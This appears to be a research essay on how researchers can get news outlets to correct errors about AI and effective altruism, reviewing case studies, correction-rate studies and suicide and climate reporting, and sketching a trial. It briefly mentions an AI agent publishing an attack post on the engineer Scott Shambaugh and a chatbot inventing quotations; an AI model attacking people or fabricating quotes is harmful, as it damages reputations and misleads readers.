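An editor who opens a complaint probably hasn't read the research and has no reason to trust the person complaining. The request should therefore let the editor check the error in a few minutes. A message from the invented Larkfield Institute might read:

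> Your story of 4 March says that "Larkfield researchers trained the chatbot to lie." We tested the chatbot, but another company trained it. I have attached our paper and marked the sentence on the first page that explains this. Could you change your sentence to "Larkfield researchers tested whether the chatbot would lie"? Your headline and your post on X repeat the error. Please let me know by tomorrow evening whether you will publish a correction.

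A good correction request quotes the exact words that are wrong, gives the right fact, attaches the evidence and suggests a replacement. It lists the other places where the error appears, since the person who fixes the article may not control the outlet's social media accounts. It also asks for a reply by a specific date, so the researcher knows when to try the next person.

A complaint about missing context needs to be equally specific. An editor can answer "You left out important details" by saying that every story leaves things out. If the complaint identifies a false belief that the omission gives readers, the editor can often correct it by adding a single clause.

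The request should leave out the story's tone and the reporter's motives. An editor can reasonably reject those complaints, and may then reject the factual one too. The request also doesn't need a theory of how the error arose, which may be wrong. Scott Shambaugh, the engineer whom Ars Technica misquoted, guessed that the reporters had directed a chatbot to his blog and that it had invented quotations because the blog blocks AI tools. The reporter, Benj Edwards, later said that he had pasted the blog's text into ChatGPT himself. Shambaugh's wrong guess didn't affect his complaint, which was that he had never said or written the quoted sentences.

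The researcher should also ask for a labelled correction, so that people who read the first version can learn of the mistake.

### How often newspapers acted

Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon, measured how often American newspapers correct their errors. His team collected 3,600 local news and feature stories from ten metropolitan dailies, including the Miami Herald and the Philadelphia Inquirer. They then asked a main source named in each story to identify any factual errors.

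According to Slate, about 69% of the sources replied, and they reported 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories, about half of the stories they checked. The newspapers published corrections to 23 of those 1,220 stories, and no newspaper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories.

Maier wrote in Nieman Reports that only about one in ten sources told the newspaper about an error. Many thought the error too small to bother with, while others thought a correction would do little good or that the newspaper would retaliate. Of the 130 who reported an error, four got a correction.

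| Stories in which the source found an error | Number | Corrected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source said they had told the newspaper | 130 | 4 | 3.1% |
| All others | 1,090 | 19 | 1.7% |
| Total | 1,220 | 23 | 1.9% |

The table shows that telling the newspaper was very rarely enough to get a correction. With only 130 complaints, though, the true success rate could be anything from under 1% to nearly 8%, so complaining might have quadrupled the chance of a correction or made no difference. Nineteen of the 23 corrections went to stories whose source had not reported complaining, so somebody else presumably noticed the mistake.

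A weakness of the study is that Maier took the sources' word for what counted as an error. Porlezza and colleagues cite older research in which reporters and sources often disagreed, and much of what sources called error was a difference of opinion. If editors turned down some complaints because the story was right, the true success rate for justified complaints was higher than 3.1%. The sources were probably not far wrong about how common errors are, though, because in 2009 researchers in Ireland checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29, a similar proportion.

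Most of the errors were also trivial, such as a wrong age or job title. People may not press complaints like these, and editors may not think they deserve a notice. If a newspaper reverses a researcher's finding, the researcher has a better claim to the editor's time. But Maier counted only hard factual errors. In the wider American survey from which his figures come, the most common complaint was that a story lacked essential information, which sources said of 28% of stories. Researchers often have that complaint about coverage of AI, and his study doesn't cover how newspapers responded to it.

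The figures are also about twenty years old. Most of the ten newspapers belonged to Knight Ridder, a chain that was broken up in 2006. At the time, a newspaper had to print its correction on another day, when many readers of the original story wouldn't see it. An online editor can change the sentence itself, which is much easier, so corrections may well be more common now. But online stories get less checking. Maier's colleague John Russial surveyed 155 newspapers and found that only half always copyedited the stories they posted online.

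Outlets also differ greatly in how they handle corrections. The New York Times published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate's columnist attributed the increase to the newspaper inviting readers to report errors, and doubted that its reporters had become sloppier. When NPR adopted a stricter policy in 2008, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years. By 2009, the Washington Post had hundreds of unread requests, a few of them five years old. Even a well-written request would have made no difference until the newspaper trained 30 editors and other staff to deal with them.

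### A charge that stayed in the article

In late 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock, published an article by Émile Torres attacking William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Torres alleged that the book's acknowledgements thanked five climate experts whom nobody had consulted.

Dawn Stover, an editor at the magazine, asked MacAskill about this before publication. He replied that his team had consulted four of the five. The team had also contacted the fifth, who had no time to comment, and it admitted crediting that person by mistake. The Bulletin printed the charge with an editor's note that gave the denial, and also posted the charge on Twitter. John Halstead, who had worked on the book's climate research, asked for a correction and an apology. The magazine refused both because it thought the note gave readers balance.

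The note gave readers both sides, which some outlets don't do. But an editor's note suits a dispute that the editor can't resolve, and Stover could have resolved this one by asking to see the team's emails with those four experts. If Halstead's account is right, the article should have said that the book credited one expert who had not advised on it. That is a real lapse, but a much smaller one than inventing five advisers. The tweet is harder to defend than the article, because people who saw only the tweet never saw the note.

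Halstead might have made it harder for the magazine to refuse a correction. He wrote that the team had already shown the magazine that the charge was false, but his letter offered to provide evidence instead of including it. It also accused Torres of sending misleading emails to the experts and pointed out that the article had Halstead's job title wrong. Four short emails, forwarded with the experts' permission, would have been harder to dismiss by citing "balance". The magazine might still have refused, because it had already heard the denial and decided to publish.

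### The Guardian and the conference venue

In June 2024 the Guardian published a story about Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley run by Oliver Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure. It reported that FTX money had helped pay for the venue, and it linked speakers at Manifest, a conference held there, to racism and eugenics.

Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), a hostile account by an attendee, lists the reporters' factual errors, such as describing Manifund, a grant programme, as a prediction market. Habryka added on Twitter that they had named the wrong registered agent and the wrong parent organisation for the company that owns the venue. Many people pointed out the errors on Twitter to the reporters, their editor and the newspaper, and the corrections came after nearly two days.

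Company records or the Manifund homepage could settle all of those points. The dispute over FTX money was harder to settle. Habryka said that no FTX funds had gone into the purchase, but Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue* reports that FTX's court filings described a $1 million deposit for the property as a loan that nobody repaid. A newspaper can legitimately report a claim in a lawsuit if it presents it as a claim. Habryka could reasonably ask the newspaper to do that and to include his denial, but his word alone couldn't show that the filing was wrong.

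The two sides also disagreed about whether the Guardian had asked for his response. The story said he hadn't replied, and he said he had never received an email. Protos reports that he replied only after publication, which fits both versions.

Quillette's writer was angrier about the Guardian article's language than about its facts, especially its description of the academic Jonathan Anomaly as a "eugenicist". The Guardian can defend that word because Anomaly had written a paper called "Defending Eugenics". The argument in his defence is that he means voluntary choices, such as screening embryos, while many readers will think of forced sterilisation. A reader could ask the Guardian to add a sentence explaining what he advocates, but the word itself isn't a factual error.

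Some effective altruists thought the errors had become a distraction. One complained that people in the movement were talking about almost nothing else and had hardly discussed the unchallenged allegation that a conference close to their community had invited people with racist ties. Correcting an error about a company's registered agent doesn't answer that allegation.

### The BBC and the words in brackets

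In May 2024, the linguist Emily Bender spoke to a BBC reporter about using chatbots to write recipes. She wanted to explain that a chatbot produces likely sequences of words and does not understand food. The published article said she "does concede that in the future more sophisticated AI may be helpful". It also quoted her as saying "you have to have a well-defined research question [to give the AI]".

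In *Correcting the Record*, Bender (2024) published screenshots and denied making any such concession. The BBC had added the words in brackets. She had been talking about a question for the engineer who designs a recipe program, but the added words turned it into a question that somebody types into a chatbot. Reporters use brackets to clarify quotations, and whoever added these words probably thought they did that. But they changed what she had said, as a recording of the interview would show.

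Two weeks after her post, the BBC added a note to *Are AI-created recipes hard to swallow?* saying that it had updated a quote from Bender, "providing a better explanation of how AI chatbots work". The timing suggests that her post prompted the change, though the note doesn't mention it. The BBC called the change a clarification, without admitting fault or mentioning her accusation that it had put words in her mouth.

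Dunya News, a Pakistani outlet, had republished the story with the sentence about what Bender "does concede", so a change on the BBC's website would not alter that copy.

### Ars Technica and the deleted story

Ars Technica acted fastest. On 13 February 2026 it published its story with the invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh. Readers, including some in the site's forum, noticed that the quotations weren't in his blog post. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh publicly asked for "a correction and an explanation of what happened". He also said that Ars Technica had never contacted him.

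The site took the story down that afternoon. The date TheWrap gives, two days later, is when the editor-in-chief published his note. A commenter on Shambaugh's blog copied a message that a staff member posted in the site's forum that Friday. It said that staff had already pulled the story and would explain after an investigation.

Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* criticised the deletion, because outlets normally correct a flawed story and leave it up. Edwards said he had asked for the story to be taken down because he was too ill to fix it. Deletion stops an outlet from spreading the false quotations, but for two days anyone who followed a link found a missing page with no explanation, and an archived copy of the original was still available. A short notice on the page that Friday, saying that the quotations were false, would have been better.

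### Annotations and fact-checkers

A critic with many objections to one article can publish a line-by-line annotation of it, as a reader did on the EA Forum with MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022). Other readers can then judge each objection next to the sentence it concerns. But an annotation doesn't oblige the magazine to do anything, and it mostly reaches people who already follow the dispute.

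The opening of that article contains several kinds of statement. It reports that Carrick Flynn, a candidate for Congress in Oregon, had voted in two of the past 30 elections and had $11 million of support from a committee that Sam Bankman-Fried had set up. Public records could show that either figure was wrong. It also reports that one voter thought Flynn was a Russian bot, which is accurate reporting if the voter said so, even if the voter was wrong. The line below the headline calls the movement "a conservative project", which can only be answered with an argument. If an annotator objects to all of these in the same tone, an editor can easily treat the whole list as a difference of opinion.

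Fact-checking organisations do similar work with more authority. Science Feedback asks scientists to annotate popular articles about their own fields and rate the articles' credibility. Full Fact, a British charity, publishes its checks and asks newspapers and politicians to correct false claims. Porlezza and colleagues described earlier projects of this kind, including MediaBugs, which passed readers' error reports to newsrooms, and the German site BildBlog, which tracks mistakes in the press. Complaints from these groups are harder to dismiss because the groups aren't defending their own reputations. They can also publish an outlet's refusal to make a correction.

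Fact-checkers often list the corrections they have won, which shows that outlets sometimes agree to make them, but calculating a success rate also requires the number of requests that outlets refused or ignored. Fact-checkers also choose important claims that they can disprove, so even a complete record would not be comparable with Maier's 3.1%, which covers wrong ages and job titles and complaints that may have been mistaken.

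### Why some requests worked

The Guardian, the BBC and Ars Technica all changed a story, and the Bulletin didn't. The clearest difference is that the Bulletin's editors already knew the charge was disputed. The other three learned of a mistake they had apparently not noticed, and could fix it without admitting to a bad decision. The Bulletin had asked about the charge and published it with the denial, so a correction would have meant conceding that its editors had judged the evidence wrongly. Halstead was asking the same people to judge it again. A researcher in that position needs new evidence or an appeal to somebody above the original editor.

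A correction is also easier to get if an outsider can check the error without relying on either side. Anyone could search Shambaugh's blog for the quotations or open Manifund's website, but the Bulletin's editors would have had to ask for private correspondence. The AI Futures Project had an even harder case when it wrote to outlets in January 2026 about reports that it had postponed its predicted doomsday. To see the error, an editor had to understand the difference between the most likely year and the median. The only outlet that answered denied any error.

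Publicity seems to help but isn't enough. The complaints to the Guardian, the BBC and Ars Technica were all public, and the New York Times corrected its Biden story within hours of Glenn Kessler's posts going viral. But Halstead published his letter too, and it was popular on the EA Forum. The letter's readers were mostly effective altruists, whose disapproval does the Bulletin little harm. Ars Technica heard from its own subscribers and from programmers, the people it writes for. A complaint probably does more good where the outlet's regular readers will see it.

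The size of the concession may also matter. The Guardian could correct the name of a registered agent and keep its story intact. By Halstead's account, Torres considered the charge about the experts the most disturbing one in the article, so withdrawing it would have been a much larger concession. Ars Technica is the exception because it withdrew a whole story, but invented quotations broke its written rules so plainly that it had little choice.

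These five cases are easy to find because somebody complained in public. If a reporter corrects a story after a private email, the only public trace is a line at the foot of the story, and if nobody answers the email, there is no trace at all. The five cases can suggest what to try, but they can't show how often a request for correction succeeds.

### Does a rebuttal spread the claim?

When Halstead published his letter, one effective altruist thanked him for writing it but downvoted it, arguing that Torres's articles are designed to provoke outrage and that discussing them prominently takes time and emotional energy for little benefit. This reader would rather never have heard of the article. Halstead replied that he was criticizing the Bulletin, from which he had expected better, and the reader conceded that it was useful to know about the magazine's standards.

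Another reader had the opposite experience. This person had heard of Torres only once before the letter, which prompted them to warn contacts in Hannover who had never heard of Torres. When those contacts later came across Torres's writing, they had already heard the other side.

One of the two worries behind the objection is that people who first see a false claim in a rebuttal will end up believing it. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick tested this in 2020, in three experiments with 1,718 participants. Some participants read corrections of false claims that were new to them. A week later, they were overall no more inclined to believe the claims than people who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections. So a clear rebuttal probably won't persuade its readers of the claim it rebuts.

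Those participants read the corrections they were given, but people online often see only a headline or follow a link. After an AI agent published its attack on him, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in places where somebody had linked directly to the agent's post instead of his account of it. This is one man's impression of comments about himself, but it suggests that a rebuttal should give the facts before it links to the article, and should have a title that states what is true. For example, "Larkfield tested a chatbot that another company trained" is a better title than "Did Larkfield train a chatbot to lie?", which would mislead somebody who reads no further.

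The other worry, which the experiments can't settle, is that a rebuttal can bring an obscure article to thousands of people who would never have seen it. It can also use up a week of a researcher's time and make a dispute look bigger than it is. These are good reasons to ignore a hostile post with 200 readers, but not the BBC, because a linguist's newsletter won't add much to the BBC's audience. It helps to compare the number of people who have already seen the claim with the number who will first hear of it from the rebuttal.

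A private request for a correction avoids both worries, since only the editor reads it. If the request fails and the story is too small to justify a public argument, a researcher can post a short factual note on their own website without promoting it. People who look up the story, including the next reporter, can then find the note.

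## Whether contact with journalists changes later coverage

A correction changes one story, but most people who complain also want the reporter to get the point right next time, or the press in general to stop repeating the mistake. Each result needs different evidence. Comparing two versions of a page shows whether a story changed. Finding out whether a complaint changed a reporter's work requires reading their later stories and estimating what those would have contained without it. For the press at large, the comparison has to cover many outlets over several years, during which the subject itself is also changing.

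Nearly all the public disputes over stories on AI and effective altruism provide evidence only about the disputed story. The BBC reworded its quotation from Emily Bender, and the Guardian fixed its errors about Manifund, but neither case is evidence of how the same reporters wrote their next articles. Ars Technica dismissed the reporter of its disputed story, so there was no later article there to check.

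A complaint could improve or worsen later coverage. A reporter who has had to correct an error may remember the correct fact and may now have someone to call about later stories. But the reporter may also resent the complaint, as some sources in Maier's study of American newspapers feared, or stop covering the subject.

### CEA's experience

Tess Newton Palmer of CEA says that correcting factual errors "rarely touches these narratives", meaning the few criticisms that recur whatever the news. For example, if a columnist argued that rich donors have too much influence over AI policy and got the date of a grant wrong, CEA could get the date corrected, but that wouldn't weaken the argument.

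She puts only part of the blame on journalists. She accepts that CEA has been better at writing for people who already share its views than for people new to its ideas, and she mentions some balanced and positive pieces in major outlets.

This is the most direct testimony from the movement's own press office, but she didn't say how many errors CEA had corrected, at which outlets, or how often they came back. Her statement is also about narratives, so it doesn't show whether a reporter who has heard from CEA repeats the same factual mistake. CEA knows which reporters it wrote to, so it could easily check by reading each one's next few articles on the movement and looking for the old error.

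One reader suggested that CEA instead test descriptions of itself on focus groups. A brewer whose lager is thought to be weak does the same with slogans until one works. These tests would show which wording the public likes, but not whether reporters would use it.

### Earning to give, 2013 to 2026

Effective altruism's longest-running effort to correct a misconception concerns earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate part of the income. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours made the idea famous, and many people came to believe that it recommends this to nearly everyone.

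The belief did not start with a false statement that the Washington Post could have corrected. When Dylan Matthews profiled young traders for the paper in 2013, he noted that the movement's founders didn't think earning to give was the best choice for most people. A forum user complained soon afterwards that the articles written in response had dropped this caveat.

80,000 Hours responded on its own blog, where it called the belief one of the most widespread misunderstandings about it and said that it had dealt with many such points before. Most of the post went on other things, mainly an argument with the columnist David Brooks over whether working in finance corrupts people. (The Daily Mail's website had meanwhile called the organisation "8,000 Hours".)

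A year later the staff went to an effective altruism conference in San Francisco and found that many attendees, who supposedly knew them best, saw them mainly as advocates of earning to give. They recorded this in *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours' public list of its errors, and thought this impression had put off people who would otherwise have been interested.

80,000 Hours published a post in 2015 denying that it thought most people should earn to give. Four staff members estimated what share of altruistic graduates from good universities, if open to any career, should earn to give in the long term, and their answers ranged from 10% to 20%. According to the post, the misconception arose partly because 80,000 Hours had led with the idea in its early marketing and had not pushed back when journalists wanted to focus on it. The idea was also simpler and more memorable than the organisation's other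 advice, and controversial enough to attract the press. The writer regretted not having realised that the organisation would have to actively steer journalists away from it.

In a 2020 review, the organisation wrote that the post containing the denial had "created a much stronger meme than we intended". The full message was that committed effective altruists rated earning to give a little too highly and that everybody else hardly considered it, but only the first part seems to have spread. Some people in the movement disagreed even with that, and one forum user answered the staff poll by suggesting a share of 50% or even 80%.

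That experience affected how 80,000 Hours handled its next misunderstanding. By early 2020 its closest readers thought it rated careers in AI, relative to other work on the long-term future, two to five times as highly as its staff did. Staff decided against a post saying that most effective altruists should not work on AI, because they feared overshooting again, and gave more prominence to other careers instead. By July 2022 they thought their recent content had probably played AI down too much. The organisation's *About* page now describes risks from advanced AI as likely the most pressing issue. Calling it an AI careers organisation was an exaggeration in 2019 but is close to right today. A correction about what an organisation believes can go out of date, so whoever asks for one should date it.

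Eleven years after the denial, the belief persists. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* page says many people think earning to give is its top recommendation for most people, "But it's not." The belief also influenced the reviews of "The Altruists" in the Los Angeles Times and the Daily Beast.

This case doesn't quite show that corrections are useless. Both reviewers were writing about a drama whose subject, Sam Bankman-Fried, is the most famous person ever to claim to be earning to give, so they are a poor sample of the press. 80,000 Hours had also held him up as a good example on its website until FTX collapsed, and it later called this a mistake it deeply regretted. It was sending reporters a mixed message by telling them not to overrate earning to give while promoting the idea's best-known practitioner. Nobody knows how common the error would be if 80,000 Hours had never complained, but a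 yearly count of articles that mention earning to give, and of how many present it as the movement's main advice, would at least show whether the error is getting rarer.

Other critics have moved on to subjects that corrections about careers couldn't affect. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that more and more of the movement's money goes to other effective altruists. Scharpf (2026), in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*, points out that the movement didn't invent cost-effective philanthropy. Four years after FTX failed, Jacobin illustrated its article with a photograph of Caroline Ellison, and Fortune illustrated Scharpf's with one of Bankman-Fried. This fits Newton Palmer's account fairly well.

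### Letters to 1,689 reporters

The best evidence that outsiders can change what reporters write later comes from American politics. In the autumn of 2014, Graves, Nyhan and Reifler ran what they describe in *Understanding innovations in journalistic practice* as the first field experiment on journalists, to find out what leads reporters to take up fact-checking, the practice of publicly testing politicians' claims. A field experiment randomly assigns people to groups and observes them in their ordinary work.

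They studied 1,689 political reporters at 82 newspapers, leaving out newspapers that already had a full-time fact-checking operation. Between late September and mid-October they sent some of the reporters three emails and two letters. In one version they stressed prestige, telling reporters that leading journalists fact-check and that doing so upholds the ideals of the profession. In the other they stressed demand, telling reporters that readers want more fact-checking. In both they added that the American Press Institute, a respected industry body, would be monitoring coverage for good examples to recommend.

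The team randomised twice. It first assigned whole newspapers to the prestige message, the demand message or no message. Then, at half of the newspapers due to get a message, it wrote to only half of the political reporters. Assistants who didn't know each newspaper's group then counted the news articles that mentioned fact-checking in the roughly six weeks up to election day.

| Message | Reporters contacted | Newspapers | Average articles mentioning fact-checking, per newspaper |
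|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 16 | 0.25 |
| Readers want it | Half | 17 | 0.76 |
| Readers want it | All | 17 | 1.06 |
| Good journalists do it | Half | 16 | 1.06 |
| Good journalists do it | All | 16 | 1.44 |

The averages rise in the order one would expect, and roughly one extra article per newspaper is a lot when 13 of the 16 newspapers in the control group published none. But the statistical evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. Only the two prestige groups differed significantly from the control group, and only on a one-sided test, which checks only for an increase. On the more usual two-sided test, each of those results would have a p-value of about 0.09, above the customary 0.05 cutoff. Graves and colleagues did get a significant two-sided result when they merged the two prestige groups, but they hadn't planned that analysis in advance. When they analyzed individual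 reporters, neither message had a significant effect. They also could not show that prestige worked better than reader demand, though the averages were higher for prestige.

The study's measure was also only loosely related to accuracy, because it counted any article that contained a term such as "fact-check". The team had planned to have people judge whether stories really tested politicians' claims, but gave up because the judges disagreed too often. It also couldn't tell who had opened the emails, so the effect on reporters who read them may be larger than the measured one.

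Still, this is a randomised trial in which unsolicited letters from academics probably changed what newspapers printed over the following weeks. The result is hard to apply to corrections. The letters flattered reporters for doing something their profession already admired and told them that a respected body was looking out for good work, whereas a complaint is about a mistake. Researchers will probably do better by appealing to what good reporters do, such as stating how many people answered a survey question, than by passing on the anger of the people covered. The trial can't confirm that, since the demand message wasn't a complaint either.

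A companion paper by the same team, *Why do journalists fact-check?* (2016), looked at newspapers in states where a local outlet had joined the fact-checking network PolitiFact. In 2012, the outlet's membership had no effect on how much fact-checking the state's other newspapers covered. Similarly, an AI researcher who educates one reporter may not change how other journalists cover the field.

### Suicide reporting

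Suicide researchers have been trying to change how the press covers their subject for longer than almost anyone else, because prominent and detailed reports can lead to further deaths by imitation. Many countries now have guidelines for reporters, and several teams have compared newspaper coverage from before and after the guidelines appeared.

The famous case is Austria, where suicides on the Vienna subway had been rising since 1984. In mid-1987 the Austrian Association for Suicide Prevention issued guidelines and began talks with the media about reporting such deaths less, or not at all. *Strategies for Reducing Suicide at Railroads*, a review of the research, reports that suicides and attempts there fell from 19 in the first half of that year to 3 in the second, and stayed low for years. The reviewers caution that this doesn't prove the guidelines were responsible. The numbers are small,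 and a count that has risen to a peak often falls back on its own. Suicides and attempts are also an indirect measure of what newspapers print.

The Swiss evidence is more useful because researchers there coded the articles. In 1991 they judged 44% of newspaper articles on suicide to be inappropriate and likely to encourage imitation. They announced the result at a national press conference, sent guidelines to every newspaper editor, and discussed both in person with the editor-in-chief of the main tabloid. When they repeated the survey in 1994, the share was 27.5%. According to *An exercise in improving suicide reporting in print media* (2000), the meeting with the tabloid's editor was "probably the most effective means of intervention". This is the researchers' impression, as they couldn't compare the tabloid with a similar one whose editor they hadn't met.

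Most of the improvement had disappeared by 2004. *Suicide reporting* (2008) reports that a third survey that year, of 513 articles, classed 41.5% as dangerous. This survey covered only the region around Bern, so part of the difference may be regional. But free daily newspapers with large circulations had appeared in the meantime. They ran a high proportion of sensational stories, and their editors hadn't been part of the original campaign. The researchers concluded that they needed a new campaign followed by continuing dialogue with editors. Anyone correcting AI coverage has a worse version of this problem, because new newsletters and channels appear every month.

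Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides*, pooled 15 studies from 11 countries. For each recommendation, they calculated a risk ratio by dividing the share of stories that followed the advice after the guidelines came out by the share that followed it before. A ratio of 1 means no change.

| Recommendation | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
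|---|---|---|
| Educate the public with accurate facts about suicide | 1.56 | 1.30 to 1.88 |
| Do not describe the method | 1.33 | 1.15 to 1.53 |
| Do not reduce a suicide to a single cause | 1.16 | 1.02 to 1.33 |
| Do not use sensational language in headlines | 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.13 |
| Do not use photographs, video or social media links | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.04 |

Only the top three of the 13 recommendations examined showed clear improvement. The result for headlines is discouraging for AI researchers, who often complain about them, though the ratio couldn't rise much if most headlines were already acceptable.

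All 15 studies compared periods before and after the guidelines without a randomised control group, so any improvement in newspapers might have happened anyway. The pooled results for single causes and for headlines also show signs that small studies with disappointing findings were not published.

Scotti Requena and colleagues suspect that personal contact explains much of the variation between countries in how well suicide-reporting guidelines work. Australia's guidelines did well on some points where others failed, and journalists there helped to write them and got briefings and visits afterwards. In Austria, suicides fell most in the regions where newspapers worked closely with the guidelines' promoters. In Canada, where some journalists opposed the guidelines, the results were poorer. But the team couldn't test the idea because many of the studies don't describe how the guidelines were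 promoted. Team members had also written several of those studies. American evidence is consistent with the idea. Tatum, Canetto and Slater, in *Suicide Coverage in U.S. Newspapers Following the Publication of the Media Guidelines*, examined articles from 2002 and 2003 in a national sample of 968 newspapers and found that coverage didn't consistently follow guidelines issued in 2001. Stories often gave the method and the location and rarely mentioned where to find help.

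An editor who accepted reporting guidelines from an AI safety group would be taking sides, and could reasonably refuse. Suicide guidelines don't raise this problem, because hardly anyone campaigns for more lurid reports of suicide. AI guidelines on narrow points, such as stating what the researchers had instructed a model to do, would be much easier to accept than guidelines on how seriously to take the risk of extinction.

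### Climate coverage

Climate scientists complained for years about false balance, the habit of giving a fringe view the same weight as the scientific consensus. A 2004 study by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff supported the complaint. In a sample of articles from four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002, just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to global warming and the view that natural variation explains it. In 2021, a team led by Lucy McAllister that included Maxwell Boykoff reported that about 90% of nearly 5,000 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in newspapers from five countries represented the science accurately.

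The two studies used different newspapers and different categories, so the difference between their figures doesn't reliably measure how much coverage changed. Coverage surely improved, but it is hard to say why. Over the same years, the evidence got stronger, governments accepted it, specialist reporters took over the beat, and scientists kept complaining. Nobody ran a comparison that could separate these causes.

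A ruling by the regulator Ofcom may have led the BBC to change its policy on covering climate change. In April 2018 Ofcom found that the Today programme had broken broadcasting rules by not sufficiently challenging false climate claims by the former chancellor Nigel Lawson. That September the BBC told its journalists that they didn't need to include a climate change denier for the sake of balance. A regulator's decision gives an editor a reason to act that a scientist's email doesn't. A policy change also reaches reporters who never heard of the original complaint, and it stays in place after those who did have left.

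This applies less to AI, because climate reporters had a consensus to report. Answers to the AI Impacts survey vary widely on the chance that AI will cause extinction, so quoting a sceptic in a story about extinction is ordinary reporting and shouldn't be counted as an error.

### What a trial on AI coverage would need

None of this research tests whether reporters make a mistake less often after someone contacts them about it, which is what AI researchers most need to know. Even the newer trial with British press offices changed only the press releases that reporters received, so its results are about single stories. A trial on later coverage is possible, but it would be larger than any the field has attempted.

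The team would first list the errors that count, before seeing any later stories. Suitable errors are easy to check, such as reporting a staged test as a real incident, or attributing an answer from 162 people to "AI researchers" in general. The team would then find reporters who had made one of these errors and randomly assign half of them to receive the contact being tested. Coders who didn't know which reporters had been contacted would read everything the reporters later wrote on the subject and mark each story that repeated a listed error.

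How many stories this takes depends on the size of the effect. Suppose that 20% of stories by reporters whom nobody contacted repeat an error, and that the team wants to be able to detect a fall to 10%. It also has to choose two risks. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of announcing an effect when contact does nothing. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. These two choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

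- Add 1.96 and 0.84 and square the result, which gives about 7.85.
- Multiply each rate by its complement and add the products: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.25.
- Multiply 7.85 by 0.25 and divide by the square of the difference between the rates, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The team needs about 196 stories in each group if every story is an independent piece of evidence, but three stories by one reporter aren't independent. A reporter who misunderstands the survey in March will probably misunderstand it in May. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if a reporter's stories are no more alike than stories by different reporters, and 1 if you can predict all of a reporter's stories from one. With three stories per reporter and a correlation of 0.3, the team has to multiply its sample by 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.6, which is called the design effect. The team then needs about 314 stories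 from 105 reporters in each group, or 210 reporters altogether.

| Repeat errors without and with contact | Stories per reporter | Stories per group | Reporters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | 1 | 196 | 196 |
| 20% and 10% | 3 | 314 | 105 |
| 20% and 10% | 10 | 726 | 73 |
| 20% and 15% | 3 | 1,444 | 482 |
| 4% and 2% | 3 | 1,821 | 607 |

Reading more stories by each reporter does surprisingly little to reduce the number of reporters needed, as the third row shows. Detecting modest effects or rare errors takes far more reporters. The 20% and the 0.3 correlation are guesses, as nobody has measured either. If the correlation were 0.6, the trial would need 144 reporters per group instead of 105. It would be sensible to first code a few hundred existing stories to find out how often these errors recur, because a rate near 4% would make the trial impractical.

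There may not be enough stories for the trial. In the English-language news that Allaham and colleagues sampled, about 1,170 articles reported existential risk over 34 months, or some 35 a month. At that rate, the roughly 630 stories the trial needs would take a year and a half to appear, even if reporters in the trial wrote all of them. The wait would be shorter than that, because coverage has grown a great deal since the sample ended in October 2024 and the errors needn't all concern extinction. But if the trial were confined to newspapers and large news sites, it would be hard to find 210 reporters who had each made a listed mistake and went on to write three relevant stories.

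Reporters also talk to each other, so advice may spread across a newsroom. In the fact-checking experiment, reporters who got no letter but worked with colleagues who did mentioned fact-checking slightly more often than reporters at newspapers where nobody got one. The difference could easily be chance, but if advice does spread, the comparison group gets some of the treatment and the trial will understate the effect. Randomising whole newsrooms avoids this problem but makes each newsroom a cluster. With nine stories from each and the same correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.4 and the trial needs about 75 newsrooms per group, or 150 in total. The fact-checking experiment had 82 newspapers.

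The comparison group should still get correction requests, because leaving known errors uncorrected for an experiment would be hard to defend, and the people misreported would probably complain anyway. The team could send every reporter an ordinary request and give half of them extra contact, such as a phone call from the researcher and an offer to check technical passages in future. The trial would then test whether personal contact adds anything to a bare correction. The suicide researchers suspect it does but haven't been able to show it.

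A reporter annoyed by a phone call might stop writing about AI. The remaining stories could then look more accurate even if no reporter had improved. So the team should count how many stories each reporter writes as well as how many contain errors, and should analyse all reporters in their assigned groups, whether or not they answered the phone. The people most willing to pay for such a trial are also the people with complaints about the press, so they shouldn't choose the coders or decide whether to publish.

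Even a large trial of this kind wouldn't show whether the press as a whole had changed its account of AI safety or effective altruism, because there is no second press to serve as a control group. The Swiss surveys are a better model for that question. Researchers would count a particular error in a fixed set of outlets before the campaign, soon after it and again years later. They could improve on the Swiss surveys by also tracking a similar error that nobody tries to correct. If both errors became rarer at the same rate, the campaign probably wasn't the reason.
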